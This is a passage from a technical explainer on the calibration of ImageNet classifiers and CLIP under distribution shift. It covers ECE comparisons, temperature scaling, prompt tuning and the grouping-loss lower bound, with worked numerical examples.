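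The table gives their results for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 21,000 classes. BiT and ConvNeXt are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are transformers. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smallest | 80.1 / 1.6 | 68.0 / 1.8 | 39.0 / 10.0 | 26.9 / 19.7 | 24.7 / 18.4 |
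| BiT, largest | 84.5 / 6.3 | 74.4 / 10.9 | 54.1 / 11.5 | 58.5 / 12.2 | 41.2 / 25.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 / 2.9 | 75.4 / 2.9 | 62.5 / 2.6 | 52.6 / 8.3 | 48.6 / 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6 / 2.4 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 66.0 / 2.9 | 61.1 / 7.5 | 52.7 / 11.2 |
| ViT-B | 77.9 / 1.4 | 65.9 / 4.7 | 43.1 / 5.3 | 23.3 / 23.5 | 18.3 / 12.7 |
| ViT-L | 84.3 / 1.7 | 74.2 / 5.5 | 61.8 / 2.9 | 46.4 / 12.6 | 46.2 / 10.6 |
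| Swin-B | 84.8 / 8.5 | 75.1 / 5.1 | 59.8 / 2.1 | 49.9 / 8.6 | 45.4 / 7.5 |

ConvNeXt-B has a lower ECE than either ViT on all four shifted sets, so a network doesn't need attention to stay fairly well calibrated. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares a more closely matched pair, a ConvNeXt and a ViT of about the same size that both reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt had an ECE of 2.5% on ImageNet and 2.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 4.3% and 4.1% for the ViT. The advantage of transformers over ResNets in 2021 probably came from newer designs and training recipes rather than from attention.

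Minderer and colleagues also reported that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet still had the best combination on the shifted sets. For individual networks, however, calibration on ImageNet is a poor guide to calibration on the shifted sets. ViT-B has the lowest ECE in the table on ImageNet but the highest on ImageNet-A, while Swin-B has the highest on ImageNet but the lowest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

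How the images are resized and cropped can also change the results. The figures above use the preparation recommended for each network. When Pinto and colleagues used one standard procedure for all of them, the largest BiT's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.5% to 78.2% and its ECE rose from 6.3% to 9.4%, while the other three families barely changed. A company that changes how its software crops photographs may therefore cause a distribution shift even if the photographs stay the same. Opposite errors within a confidence level may also cancel in these ECEs, a possibility that Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested on ViT and ConvNeXt networks.

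### Pre-training helps mainly on unfamiliar images

On in-distribution images, the amount of pre-training data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small BiT had an ECE on ImageNet of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively, and a larger one had 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. Longer pre-training made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one comparison, classification error fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%.

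Pinto and colleagues compared versions of ConvNeXt-B with and without pre-training on ImageNet-21K, and their results look very different once the images change.

| ConvNeXt-B, ECE in % | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pre-training | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| With pre-training | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

The first column shows little benefit from pre-training, but on drawings and the difficult photographs, pre-training reduces ECE by more than half. For Swin-B, it raised ECE on ImageNet from 5.1% to 8.5% but lowered it on all four shifted sets.

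Part of the explanation may be that a larger collection leaves fewer unfamiliar inputs. Whether a drawing of a dog counts as shifted depends on everything the network has learned from, including the pre-training images. If so, pre-training should help less when the new task has little in common with those images. Hekler and colleagues found a sign of this. When they fine-tuned pre-trained networks on photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with corruption for every design, including those whose ECE had fallen on ImageNet. A larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compares training from scratch with fine-tuning across medical and other natural shifts.

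### Underconfidence on familiar images

The three underconfident networks in Hekler and colleagues' study, whose ECE fell under corruption, were ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. BEiT and EVA are transformers pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, with an ECE of 9.4%. The older ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 3.8%. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the three newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

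A network's ECE can fall without the network getting better at judging unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clear photographs, with a mean confidence of 77%, and that in fog its accuracy drops quickly and its confidence more slowly. Suppose also that, within each group of photographs, its scores are all too low or all too high, so that ECE is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The table also includes a version of the network that the developer has recalibrated on clear photographs.

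| Photographs | Accuracy | Original confidence | Original ECE | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 86% | 77% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Light fog | 70% | 69% | 1% | 79% | 9% |
| Dense fog | 50% | 58% | 8% | 69% | 19% |

The original network is underconfident on clear photographs. In light fog it looks almost perfectly calibrated, but only because its accuracy has fallen to about where its confidence already was. In denser fog it becomes overconfident. Recalibrating on clear photographs removes the initial underconfidence, which had hidden how slowly the network's confidence falls in fog.

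Fitting the temperature on clean photographs also raised EVA's ECE, by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of corruption and 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no scaling. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% on ImageNet and still helped on ImageNetV2, but it made calibration worse on ImageNet-A.

Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in 2021, in a family of networks called EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Its ECE also improved under corruption, but after temperature scaling it rose with corruption, as in every other family. They suspected label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain by setting the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreading the remainder over the other classes. To test this, they trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on the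 strength of the corruption. After scaling, the networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength. Smoothing had mostly moved confidence to a level that happened to suit a certain amount of shift.

Hekler and colleagues mention design, pre-training data and training techniques as possible causes of the underconfidence in their networks, but they did not isolate the cause. They do have evidence that the newer networks are better in ways that lower starting confidence can't explain. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed less under shift in the newer networks than in the older ones. After recalibration on clean photographs, the newer networks also had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift.

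The degree of underconfidence in these networks is less certain. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4% for ConvNeXt-B, more than three times what Pinto and colleagues (2.9%) and Vishniakov and colleagues (2.5%) found. All three studies describe a ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned on the standard one. Hekler and colleagues' copy was slightly more accurate, so they may have used different weights or a different image size, but none of the studies settles this. Vishniakov and colleagues also call their ConvNeXt slightly underconfident, which supports the direction of Hekler and colleagues' result but not its size. A developer who downloads a ConvNeXt can't assume that any of the three figures applies to that copy.

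### How CLIP turns class names into probabilities

The networks so far have a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, can classify images into any classes a user names, without training on that task. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. In training, the vectors of pictures and their own captions move closer together. To classify a picture, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model compares the picture's vector v with the vector tₖ of each prompt:

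pₖ = exp(cos(v, tₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ) / τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a temperature with the same role as T in temperature scaling. The choice of τ strongly affects the probabilities, because the similarities for different classes tend to be close together. Suppose they are 0.30 for "dog", 0.27 for "wolf" and 0.25 for "fox". With τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. With τ = 0.02, "dog" gets 0.77, and with τ = 0.01 it gets 0.95. Changing τ doesn't change the predicted class, so we can't use accuracy to choose τ.

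*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP, a related model, give nearly uniform probabilities. To correct this, it fits τ on unlabelled pictures from the new data, matching the model's probabilities as closely as possible to those of an ordinary classifier for the task. The paper notes, however, that the ordinary classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift. A τ fitted to match it will presumably reproduce some of that overconfidence.

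The list of classes also affects confidence. If the user adds "coyote" to the example, with a similarity of 0.29, the probability of "dog" at τ = 0.01 drops from 0.95 to 0.70 for the same picture and model. Calibration results for one list of names therefore don't apply to a longer list, particularly if the new names resemble the old ones.

The wording of the prompts also affects calibration. *C-TPT* (2024) tested 320 hand-written prompts with one version of CLIP on 11 datasets. Prompts with nearly the same accuracy could have clearly different calibration errors, so choosing a prompt by accuracy alone does not ensure good calibration.

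Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and later papers often cite this as a general property of the model. But Vishniakov and colleagues found that two CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, were overconfident. These models, trained on about 400 million captioned images, had ECEs of 7.3% and 8.5% on ImageNet and 13.3% and 14.1% on ImageNet-R. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different models, since Minderer and colleagues had used OpenAI's own. CLIP may therefore be well calibrated only in particular versions.

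### What happens after prompt tuning

Users who have some labelled pictures can adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which keeps the network's weights fixed and replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from those pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls the classes used in this training "base classes" and the task's other classes "new classes". For example, a shop might tune the prompts on 50 kinds of shoe and later add 50 more by name.

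Some methods try to protect accuracy on the new classes. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) describes one, CoCoOp, in which a small extra network adjusts the prompt for each picture. The paper notes that good accuracy from such methods does not show whether their probabilities are reliable.

According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), tuning makes the model underconfident on base classes, because the gap between the raw outputs for the leading class and its competitors becomes too small, and overconfident on new classes, because the gap becomes too large. Small changes in the vectors are enough to cause visible errors. With two classes and τ = 0.01, increasing the gap in similarity from 0.02 to 0.04 raises confidence from 0.88 to 0.98.

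No single temperature can correct both errors. A smaller τ raises confidence on all classes, which helps on the base classes but makes the new ones worse, and a larger τ does the reverse. The shop in the example has labelled pictures only for the base classes, so ordinary temperature scaling would choose the smaller τ and increase the overconfidence on shoes the shop adds later. The 2026 paper instead changes the tuning by adding two terms to the training loss. One controls the gaps, and the other keeps the statistics of the tuned vectors close to those of the original CLIP.

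### Does a larger network solve the problem?

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues still saw a weak form of this trend on familiar photographs, but under strong corruption, larger models were better calibrated in most model families, especially after temperature scaling. Vishniakov and colleagues' results for ConvNeXt follow the same pattern. Between the smallest version (29 million weights) and the largest (350 million), ECE rose from 2.1% to 3.1% on ImageNet but fell from 7.3% to 2.3% on ImageNet-R.

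Other results don't fit. Pinto and colleagues' largest BiT has 936 million weights, over ten times as many as ConvNeXt-B. It is more accurate than the smallest BiT on all four shifted sets, but its ECE is lower only on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, its ECE is 10.9%, compared with 1.8% for the smallest BiT. From ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-XL, ECE on drawings rose from 8.9% to 11.2% while accuracy improved by four percentage points. Pinto and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling, so some of the increase may be overconfidence that recalibration would remove. A developer who uses the scores without recalibrating them would still get worse-calibrated scores from the larger network.

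Vishniakov and colleagues' CLIP models show how easily better calibration can be wrongly attributed to model size. ECE fell from 7.3% to 3.0% on ImageNet and from 13.3% to 9.4% on ImageNet-R between the base and large ViT versions, but the large model was also trained on about two billion captioned images, five times as many as the base model had. The next larger model had 632 million weights instead of 304 million and was trained on the same two billion images. Its accuracy on ImageNet was higher (77.3% versus 74.8%), but its ECE was slightly worse on both test sets.

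### Higher accuracy is a separate benefit

CLIP also shows that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. In Vishniakov and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, the base CLIP models were more accurate than their supervised counterparts but had ECEs more than three times as high. CLIP is therefore the better choice for picking a single label for each cartoon, but its scores would need recalibrating before a user could trust them.

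Pinto and colleagues report an apparently more serious problem with ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-R. Its ECE was only 2.6%, but by their measure of ranking it tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. These results can hardly both be true. If answers with 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time and answers with 0.4 confidence about 40% of the time, right answers must have higher confidence on average, unless nearly all the scores are about the same. Vishniakov and colleagues independently measured almost the same ECE, so the ranking figures are more likely to be wrong than the ECE.

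To weigh accuracy against calibration, Minderer and colleagues compared pairs of networks by the cost of using each one when it may pass cases to a person. In one pair, the larger BiT had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, but the smaller one had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The larger BiT had the lower cost as long as it passed on no more than about 70% of cases, and most other pairs gave similar results.

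However, the calculation favours accuracy by design. It compares the networks when each passes on the same share of cases, chosen by lowest confidence. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases are passed on, so calibration as such can't affect the outcome. The result applies to a hospital whose radiologists can review a fixed number of scans a day. If the hospital instead files every scan with confidence above 0.99, an overconfident network will cause it to file too many, and the network is more likely to be wrong about the extra scans.

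## Errors that cancel within one confidence level: ImageNet networks on new images

A network can have an ECE near zero and still, at some confidence level, be overconfident on half the images and underconfident on the other half. Grouping loss, the average variance of the true probability Q within a level set, measures such differences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to estimate part of this loss from ordinary test data with one label per image. They applied the method to 27 networks trained on ImageNet, testing each on ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted copies, and ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions.

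The ordinary test set has only 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, too few to study every class separately. The analysis therefore covers only the class that the network picks, so Q is the probability that the pick is correct.

### How the estimator works

One label doesn't reveal Q for an image, but a few dozen labels give a fair estimate of the average Q in a group of images, because that average is the network's accuracy on the group. Suppose a network classifies 200 images with confidence 0.6. It is right on 80% of those with a plain background and on 40% of those with a cluttered one. Q must then vary within this level set. The estimator searches for such groups automatically:

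1. Divide the labelled test images into two halves with the same distribution of confidence scores.
2. Sort the images into 15 bins of equal width by confidence.
3. In each bin, fit a decision tree to the first half. A decision tree divides the images again and again by asking whether some number is above or below a cut-off. The numbers here are the network's last-layer features, from which its final layer calculates the class scores. The tree chooses the cut-offs that best predict whether the network's answer is right, and each group at the end of the process is called a region.
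4. Measure the network's accuracy in each region on the second half.
5. Calculate how much these accuracies vary around the accuracy of the whole bin.
6. Subtract the variation that comes from small samples and from pooling different scores in one bin.

The network's result is the average over bins, weighted by the number of images in each. Perez-Lebel and colleagues allowed at most one region for every 30 images in a bin. With thousands of features to choose from, a tree will always find some split that looks good on the first half. But if the pattern arose by chance, the regions will have about the same accuracy on the second half, so on average the split adds nothing to the estimate.

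They also drew the results as a grouping diagram, which adds the accuracy of each region to the usual plot of accuracy against confidence. For this diagram, they split each bin into only two regions of equal size. The farther apart the two points in a bin are, the more the errors cancel. They greyed out any region whose 95% confidence interval includes the accuracy of the whole bin, since the difference may be due to chance.

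### One bin in numbers

Let a bin contain n images, of which the network gets a fraction c right, and let region j contain nⱼ images with accuracy μⱼ. The simplest estimate of the variation, called the plug-in value, is

plug-in value = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × (μⱼ − c)²

In the example with 200 images, each of the two regions has 100 images. The network classifies 80 correctly in one region and 40 in the other, so the accuracy of the bin is 0.6 and the plug-in value is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.040.

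This value is too high on average, because measured accuracies differ by chance even when the true ones are equal. The correction is

sampling bias = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × μⱼ(1 − μⱼ) / (nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c) / (n − 1)

Here the sampling bias is 0.0020 − 0.0012 = 0.0008, so the debiased value is about 0.039. If each region had only 10 images, with 8 correct in one and 4 in the other, the plug-in value would still be 0.040. But the sampling bias would be 0.0222 − 0.0126 = 0.0096, and the debiased value would be about 0.030.

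The correction matters at the sample sizes used in the experiments. If a bin has many regions of 30 images, all with a true accuracy of 0.6, the plug-in value averages about 0.008 when it should be 0. The final estimates for nine of the 27 networks on ImageNet-R are no larger than that.

### The variation that binning creates

Pooling different scores in one bin also creates apparent grouping loss. In the earlier bin from 0.6 to 0.7, accuracy was 72% at one score and 58% at the other, with half the cases at each. If Q is the same for all cases with the same score, the grouping loss is zero, but the variance of Q within the bin is 0.07² = 0.0049.

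Binning distorts the calibration loss in the opposite direction. In the same example, the true calibration loss is 0.10² = 0.01, but the measured loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning can only lower the calibration loss and raise the grouping loss, so the two errors partly cancel when the losses are added.

To remove the artificial grouping loss, they fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtract the variance of that curve within each bin. For a calibrated network with 15 bins, this variance can't exceed 1/900, or about 0.001. For a badly calibrated network, accuracy may change steeply within a bin, so the result depends more on how well the curve fits.

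### Why the result is a lower bound

Variance within a level set has two parts:

variance of Q = variance of the regions' average Q + average variance of Q within the regions

The estimator measures only the first part. The second can't be negative, so the true grouping loss is at least as large as the first part, apart from estimation error. Using more regions and choosing them better moves variance from the second part to the first, which brings the bound closer to the true value.

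The bound can be far below the true grouping loss. In the bin with 80 and 40 correct answers, if every image in the first region has Q = 0.8 and every image in the second has Q = 0.4, the grouping loss is 0.04. If instead the content of each image fully determines whether the network's answer is right, Q is either 0 or 1 and the grouping loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both cases produce the same labels on average, and the estimator returns about 0.039 for both.

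On simulated data with a known grouping loss, the bound was close to the true value once the regions were small enough. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend about a dozen images per region, since the formula doesn't work for a region with fewer than two. They acknowledge that a tree may approximate more complicated level sets badly. The bound is therefore a good reason to reject a network when it is high, but not to accept one when it is low.

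### Results for 27 networks

ImageNet-C consists of copies of the ImageNet test photographs altered by 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used two versions, both at the highest strength. The mixed version applied one randomly chosen corruption to each photograph, and the other added artificial snow to every photograph. The table shows median results over the 27 networks before recalibration.

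| Test images | Median calibration loss | Median grouping bound | Largest grouping bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.003 (EfficientNet-B7) |
| Mixed corruptions | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.016 (ViT L-16, ConvNeXt Large) |
| Snow | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.030 (ConvNeXt Large) |
| ImageNet-R | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.055 (ConvNeXt Large) |

The square root of a grouping bound is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the probabilities. A bound of 0.055 means that the true probabilities within a confidence level have a standard deviation of at least 0.23. For example, ConvNeXt Large could be right on 73% of one half of the drawings and toys to which it gives confidence 0.5, and on 27% of the other half.

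Grouping images with different chances of being classified correctly also accounts for a large share of the network's total loss. After perfect recalibration, the expected Brier score for right and wrong answers is the average of C(1 − C), which can't exceed a(1 − a) for a network with accuracy a. ConvNeXt Large is right on 34.8% of ImageNet-R, so its loss after recalibration is at most 0.227, and roughly a quarter or more of that loss comes from the grouping.

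The next table shows individual networks, with the calibration loss first and the grouping bound second. Inception and AlexNet are older convolutional networks.

| Network | Mixed corruptions | Snow | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.002 / 0.016 | 0.002 / 0.030 | 0.029 / 0.055 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.005 / 0.008 | 0.011 / 0.021 | 0.017 / 0.036 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.004 / 0.016 | 0.007 / 0.013 | 0.096 / 0.044 |
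| ViT B-16 | 0.001 / 0.007 | 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.044 / 0.019 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.031 / 0.002 | 0.070 / 0.020 | 0.082 / 0.020 |
| Inception | 0.171 / −0.006 | 0.194 / 0.000 | 0.200 / 0.006 |
| AlexNet | 0.029 / 0.001 | 0.051 / 0.002 | 0.063 / 0.003 |

ViT L-16 would pass an ordinary calibration check on the mixed corruptions. Its calibration loss of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But the lower bound on its grouping loss is four times its calibration loss, so the true probabilities within a confidence level have a standard deviation of at least 13 points. Recalibrating the network would correct the gap between confidence and accuracy but not this larger variation within confidence levels.

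Inception on ImageNet-R is the opposite case, with a calibration loss of 0.200, corresponding to a typical gap of 45 points, and a grouping bound of only 0.006. Its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but recalibrating on labelled images from the new collection removes nearly all of that error. Calibration loss exceeds the grouping bound for most networks. The exceptions are the two ConvNeXts and the two ViTs on both corrupted sets, and the two ConvNeXts and GoogLeNet on ImageNet-R. These include some of the newest and most accurate networks in the comparison, which a developer would be most likely to choose.

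The figures for EfficientNet-B7 and Inception need some caution because they may partly reflect how the images were resized. Perez-Lebel and colleagues included B7, a much larger version of EfficientNet-B0, as the best version of its family, but in their results it reaches only 73.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 77.7% for B0. A likely cause is that they prepared the images at a size that doesn't suit B7. Inception is also designed for larger images than most of the other networks, and it has the highest calibration loss on all four test sets. Pinto and colleagues' results for BiT showed how much image preparation can change both accuracy and ECE.

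### Why recalibration does not help

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also recalibrated every network with isotonic regression. They fitted it on half of the new images, using labels from the shifted data that developers often lack. This reduced the calibration loss to 0.001 or less for every network on every test set, but the grouping bound hardly changed. On ImageNet-R, it went from 0.055 to 0.060 for ConvNeXt Large and from 0.044 to 0.043 for ViT L-16.

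The reason takes only a few lines to prove. Let S′ be the recalibrated score, which is a function of the original score S. If we divide the images with a given S′ according to their original score, the variance formula gives

Var(Q | S′) = E[Var(Q | S) | S′] + Var(C | S′)

since the average of Q at each original score is C. Averaging over all images gives

grouping loss of S′ = grouping loss of S + E[Var(C | S′)]

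If the recalibration is invertible, each S′ corresponds to only one S and therefore to one C. If it is perfect, S′ equals C. Either way, S′ determines C, so the last term is zero and the grouping loss stays the same. Otherwise, that term is zero or positive. Recalibration of this kind can therefore increase the grouping loss, by giving the same new score to cases with different accuracies, but can never reduce it.

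Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe grouping loss as the information lost when a network compresses an input into a score, which no function of the score can restore. The proof doesn't quite cover temperature scaling with many classes, which can move inputs between confidence levels.

After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny's calibration curve on ImageNet-R lies almost exactly on the diagonal, but the grouping diagram shows that the network is still strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in the other. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked at the images and concluded that the two regions seem to differ in how realistic the picture is or in the type of rendition.

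ImageNet-R includes the type of each picture, which allowed a more direct check by comparing accuracy across types at the same confidence. Sketches and art were classified correctly more often than the average picture with the same score, while embroidery, cartoons and tattoos were classified correctly less often. If a company recalibrates a network on the whole collection and then receives mostly tattoos, the network will be overconfident again. The limit derived earlier for the change in accuracy at a given score is sd(w | S) × sd(Q | S). If the mix of pictures changes as much as the mix of patients did at the clinic, where sd(w | S) was 0.6, and Q has a standard deviation of 0.23, then accuracy at a given score can change by up to 0.14. The limit may be higher, because 0.23 is a lower bound.

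### Why mixed corruptions show less than snow alone

The median bound is lower for the mixture of 19 corruptions (0.003) than for snow alone (0.009), even though the mixture is more varied. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that the effects of different corruptions cancel. Suppose that at confidence 0.5, a network is right on 70% of bright pictures and 30% of dark ones in snow, and that these rates are reversed for blur. With snow alone, splitting the pictures by brightness gives a grouping loss of 0.04. In an equal mixture of snow and blur, the network is right on half of the bright pictures and half of the dark ones, so the same split shows no grouping loss.

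In this example, mixing hides the grouping loss but doesn't remove it. The true probabilities vary as much as before, and a tree that first separated snow from blur would capture all the variation. But the tree may not have enough images to do that. With 50,000 photographs and 19 corruptions, the half used for fitting has only about 1,300 images per corruption, spread over 15 bins.

The results give some support to a simpler explanation, that snow is a harder shift for these networks than the average corruption. The calibration loss, which doesn't depend on the tree, is also higher for snow than for the mixture in 26 of the 27 networks and equal in the other. The grouping bound is higher for snow in only 21 networks, equal in one and lower in five, including both ViTs. Since Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested no other corruption by itself, they can't tell cancellation from a peculiarity of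 snow. Computing the bound for each of the 19 corruptions separately would settle the question. In any case, a random mixture is an unreliable test of a network for a particular use, because the bound may be low for the mixture even if each condition by itself would reveal a problem.

### The 800 classes that ImageNet-R leaves out

All 27 networks choose among 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R contains pictures of only 200 of them. Researchers can discard the other 800 outputs before calculating probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues do not mention doing this when they describe their method. They apply the softmax to the network's outputs and take the class with the highest probability. Their accuracies are consistent with keeping all 1,000 outputs. ConvNeXt Large is right on 34.8% of the pictures, whereas Pinto and colleagues reported 62.5% for the smaller ConvNeXt-B, although additional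 pre-training probably explains part of the difference.

If the networks kept all their outputs, some of the grouping loss has a trivial cause. An answer from the 800 absent classes is always wrong, so Q is zero for it at every confidence level. Suppose that at some level, 30% of the answers name an absent class and the rest are right half the time. The accuracy is then 0.35, and the difference between the two kinds of answer alone produces a grouping loss of 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525, almost as much as the largest bound in the study. A tree could detect much of this loss, because it splits on the same features that lead a network to name an absent class.

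Whether this counts against the result depends on the application. A company that knows which 200 products it sells can discard the other outputs and should test the network that way. If any of the 1,000 classes might come up, it has to keep all the outputs, and the grouping loss is real. The results for corrupted photographs don't have this problem, because ImageNet-C keeps all 1,000 classes. That makes them better evidence of hidden errors in these networks, even though the bounds are smaller.

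### Comparing one network with another

Perez-Lebel and colleagues observe that the most accurate networks tend to have the highest grouping bounds. AlexNet, the least accurate, has the lowest at 0.003. They also point out an exception on ImageNet-R, where ViT B-16 is slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt Tiny (30.1% versus 29.0%) but has a much lower bound (0.019 versus 0.036).

But each bound comes from a tree that uses the network's own features. A tree can separate tattoos from toys and measure the difference in accuracy if the network's features clearly distinguish them, but if the features barely do, the difference stays within the tree's regions and is left out of the bound. AlexNet's low bound may only mean that its features are poor. A higher bound can be a sign of better features, and even of errors that would be easier to correct with labels from the new data.

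Accuracy also limits the grouping loss, which can't exceed a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. On ImageNet-R, this limit is 0.110 for AlexNet and 0.227 for ConvNeXt Large. The bound is 3% of the limit for AlexNet and 24% for ConvNeXt Large, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain the difference in bounds, though the networks' different features still might. A fair comparison would divide the images in the same way for every network, for instance by type of rendition or by the features of another model.

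*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) combines grouping loss and irreducible loss in one quantity, the sharpness gap, which requires only the observed frequencies at each score and no estimate of Q. In principle, this lets us compare networks' grouping losses without a tree. If we evaluate the full list of class probabilities, the irreducible loss depends only on the images and their labels, so any difference between two networks' sharpness gaps on the same images is a difference in grouping loss. In practice, as with joint calibration, the frequencies are very hard to estimate for 1,000 classes. If we evaluate only the class each network picks, the irreducible loss also depends on the pick, so we can no longer attribute a difference in sharpness gaps to grouping loss alone. We also can't tell from a single network's sharpness gap how much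 of its loss is avoidable.

### Is there really little grouping loss on ordinary photographs?

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found no substantial grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs for any network, and they suggest that grouping loss is stronger under distribution shift. The measured lower bound is higher under shift, but the true grouping loss on ordinary photographs may also be large.

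After perfect recalibration, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss add up to the average of C(1 − C). If a photograph's label is nearly always clear on careful inspection, then Q is close to 0 or 1, the irreducible loss is close to zero, and the grouping loss makes up almost the whole sum. ConvNeXt Large is right on 84.1% of ordinary photographs. Suppose that, once recalibrated, it gives 60% of them a confidence of 0.98, 25% a confidence of 0.80 and 15% a confidence of 0.35, which together imply an accuracy of 84%. The average of C(1 − C) is then about 0.086, while the network's grouping bound is 0.002, so the bound obtained with the tree would capture about 2% of the grouping loss.

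Some ImageNet photographs are ambiguous, for example because they show several objects and the label names only one, so part of the 0.086 would be irreducible. But few people would claim that 98% of it is. A bound near zero shows only that the tree couldn't separate the photographs the network gets right from those it gets wrong.

The choice of features makes that outcome likely. Training fits the final layer's probabilities to the labels as closely as the last-layer features allow. If one of those features still predicted mistakes on familiar images in a simple way, adjusting the layer further could usually have reduced the training loss. Few simple patterns should therefore remain on photographs like those in the training data. The final layer was not fitted to drawings or images with snow, so such patterns can be common there. This would explain why the bound for ConvNeXt Large rises from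 0.002 to 0.055 even though the limit a(1 − a) rises only from 0.134 to 0.227. Features from an earlier layer or another network might reveal more on ordinary photographs.

Grouping loss can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it will sometimes be negative when the true value is near zero. On ordinary photographs, 17 of the 27 estimates are −0.001 or lower, too many for chance alone. After isotonic regression, only AlexNet's estimate is that low, and Inception's rises from −0.007 to 0.001. The correction for binning probably subtracts slightly too much when a network isn't calibrated. Differences of one or two thousandths between networks therefore mean little, but this error is much too small to explain the bounds on snow or ImageNet-R.

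Other work shows that errors do cancel on familiar data if one divides the cases the right way. Yang and colleagues give one example in a two-class CIFAR-10 task, but they used the labels to help pick the groups, and a developer doesn't have labels at prediction time.

Yang and colleagues also tried to learn groups from the last-layer features. Their method divides the images into two groups, fits a separate temperature for each, and averages the results over 20 different divisions. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet fell only from 1.82% with a single temperature to 1.74%. A VGG network on CIFAR-100 improved more, from 4.85% to 4.14%. The small gain on ImageNet would be expected if last-layer features contain few simple patterns there. But the ECE is a poor test of this method, because it is barely affected by errors that cancel within a bin. They would have needed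 to report the Brier score or the grouping bound to show how much of the grouping loss they removed.

In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) ran a simulation with known true probabilities. They trained a classifier on 2,000 cases with 100 input numbers each and used another 2,000 labelled cases from the same source for calibration. For each test case, they calculated the label frequency among the 50 calibration cases with the most similar features. For borderline cases, with true probabilities between 0.35 and 0.65, this local frequency was off by 0.097 on average and the classifier's own score by 0.107. Over all test cases, the classifier's score had the smaller average error, at 0.094 versus 0.106. Even without a shift, then, the features contained some information that the score had lost, but only in part of the data. Their method therefore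 moves a recalibrated score towards the local frequency only to the extent that nearby labelled cases support it. Under distribution shift, those labelled cases would have to come from the new data.

### What a second label would add

Because a single label can't distinguish a doubtful image from a mixture of easy and impossible ones, no improvement to the tree will completely solve the problem. A second independent label for each image would help a great deal. If an image has true probability Q, two independent labels both agree with the network's answer with probability Q². Within a level set, therefore,

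variance of Q = P(both labels agree with the network) − P(one label agrees)²

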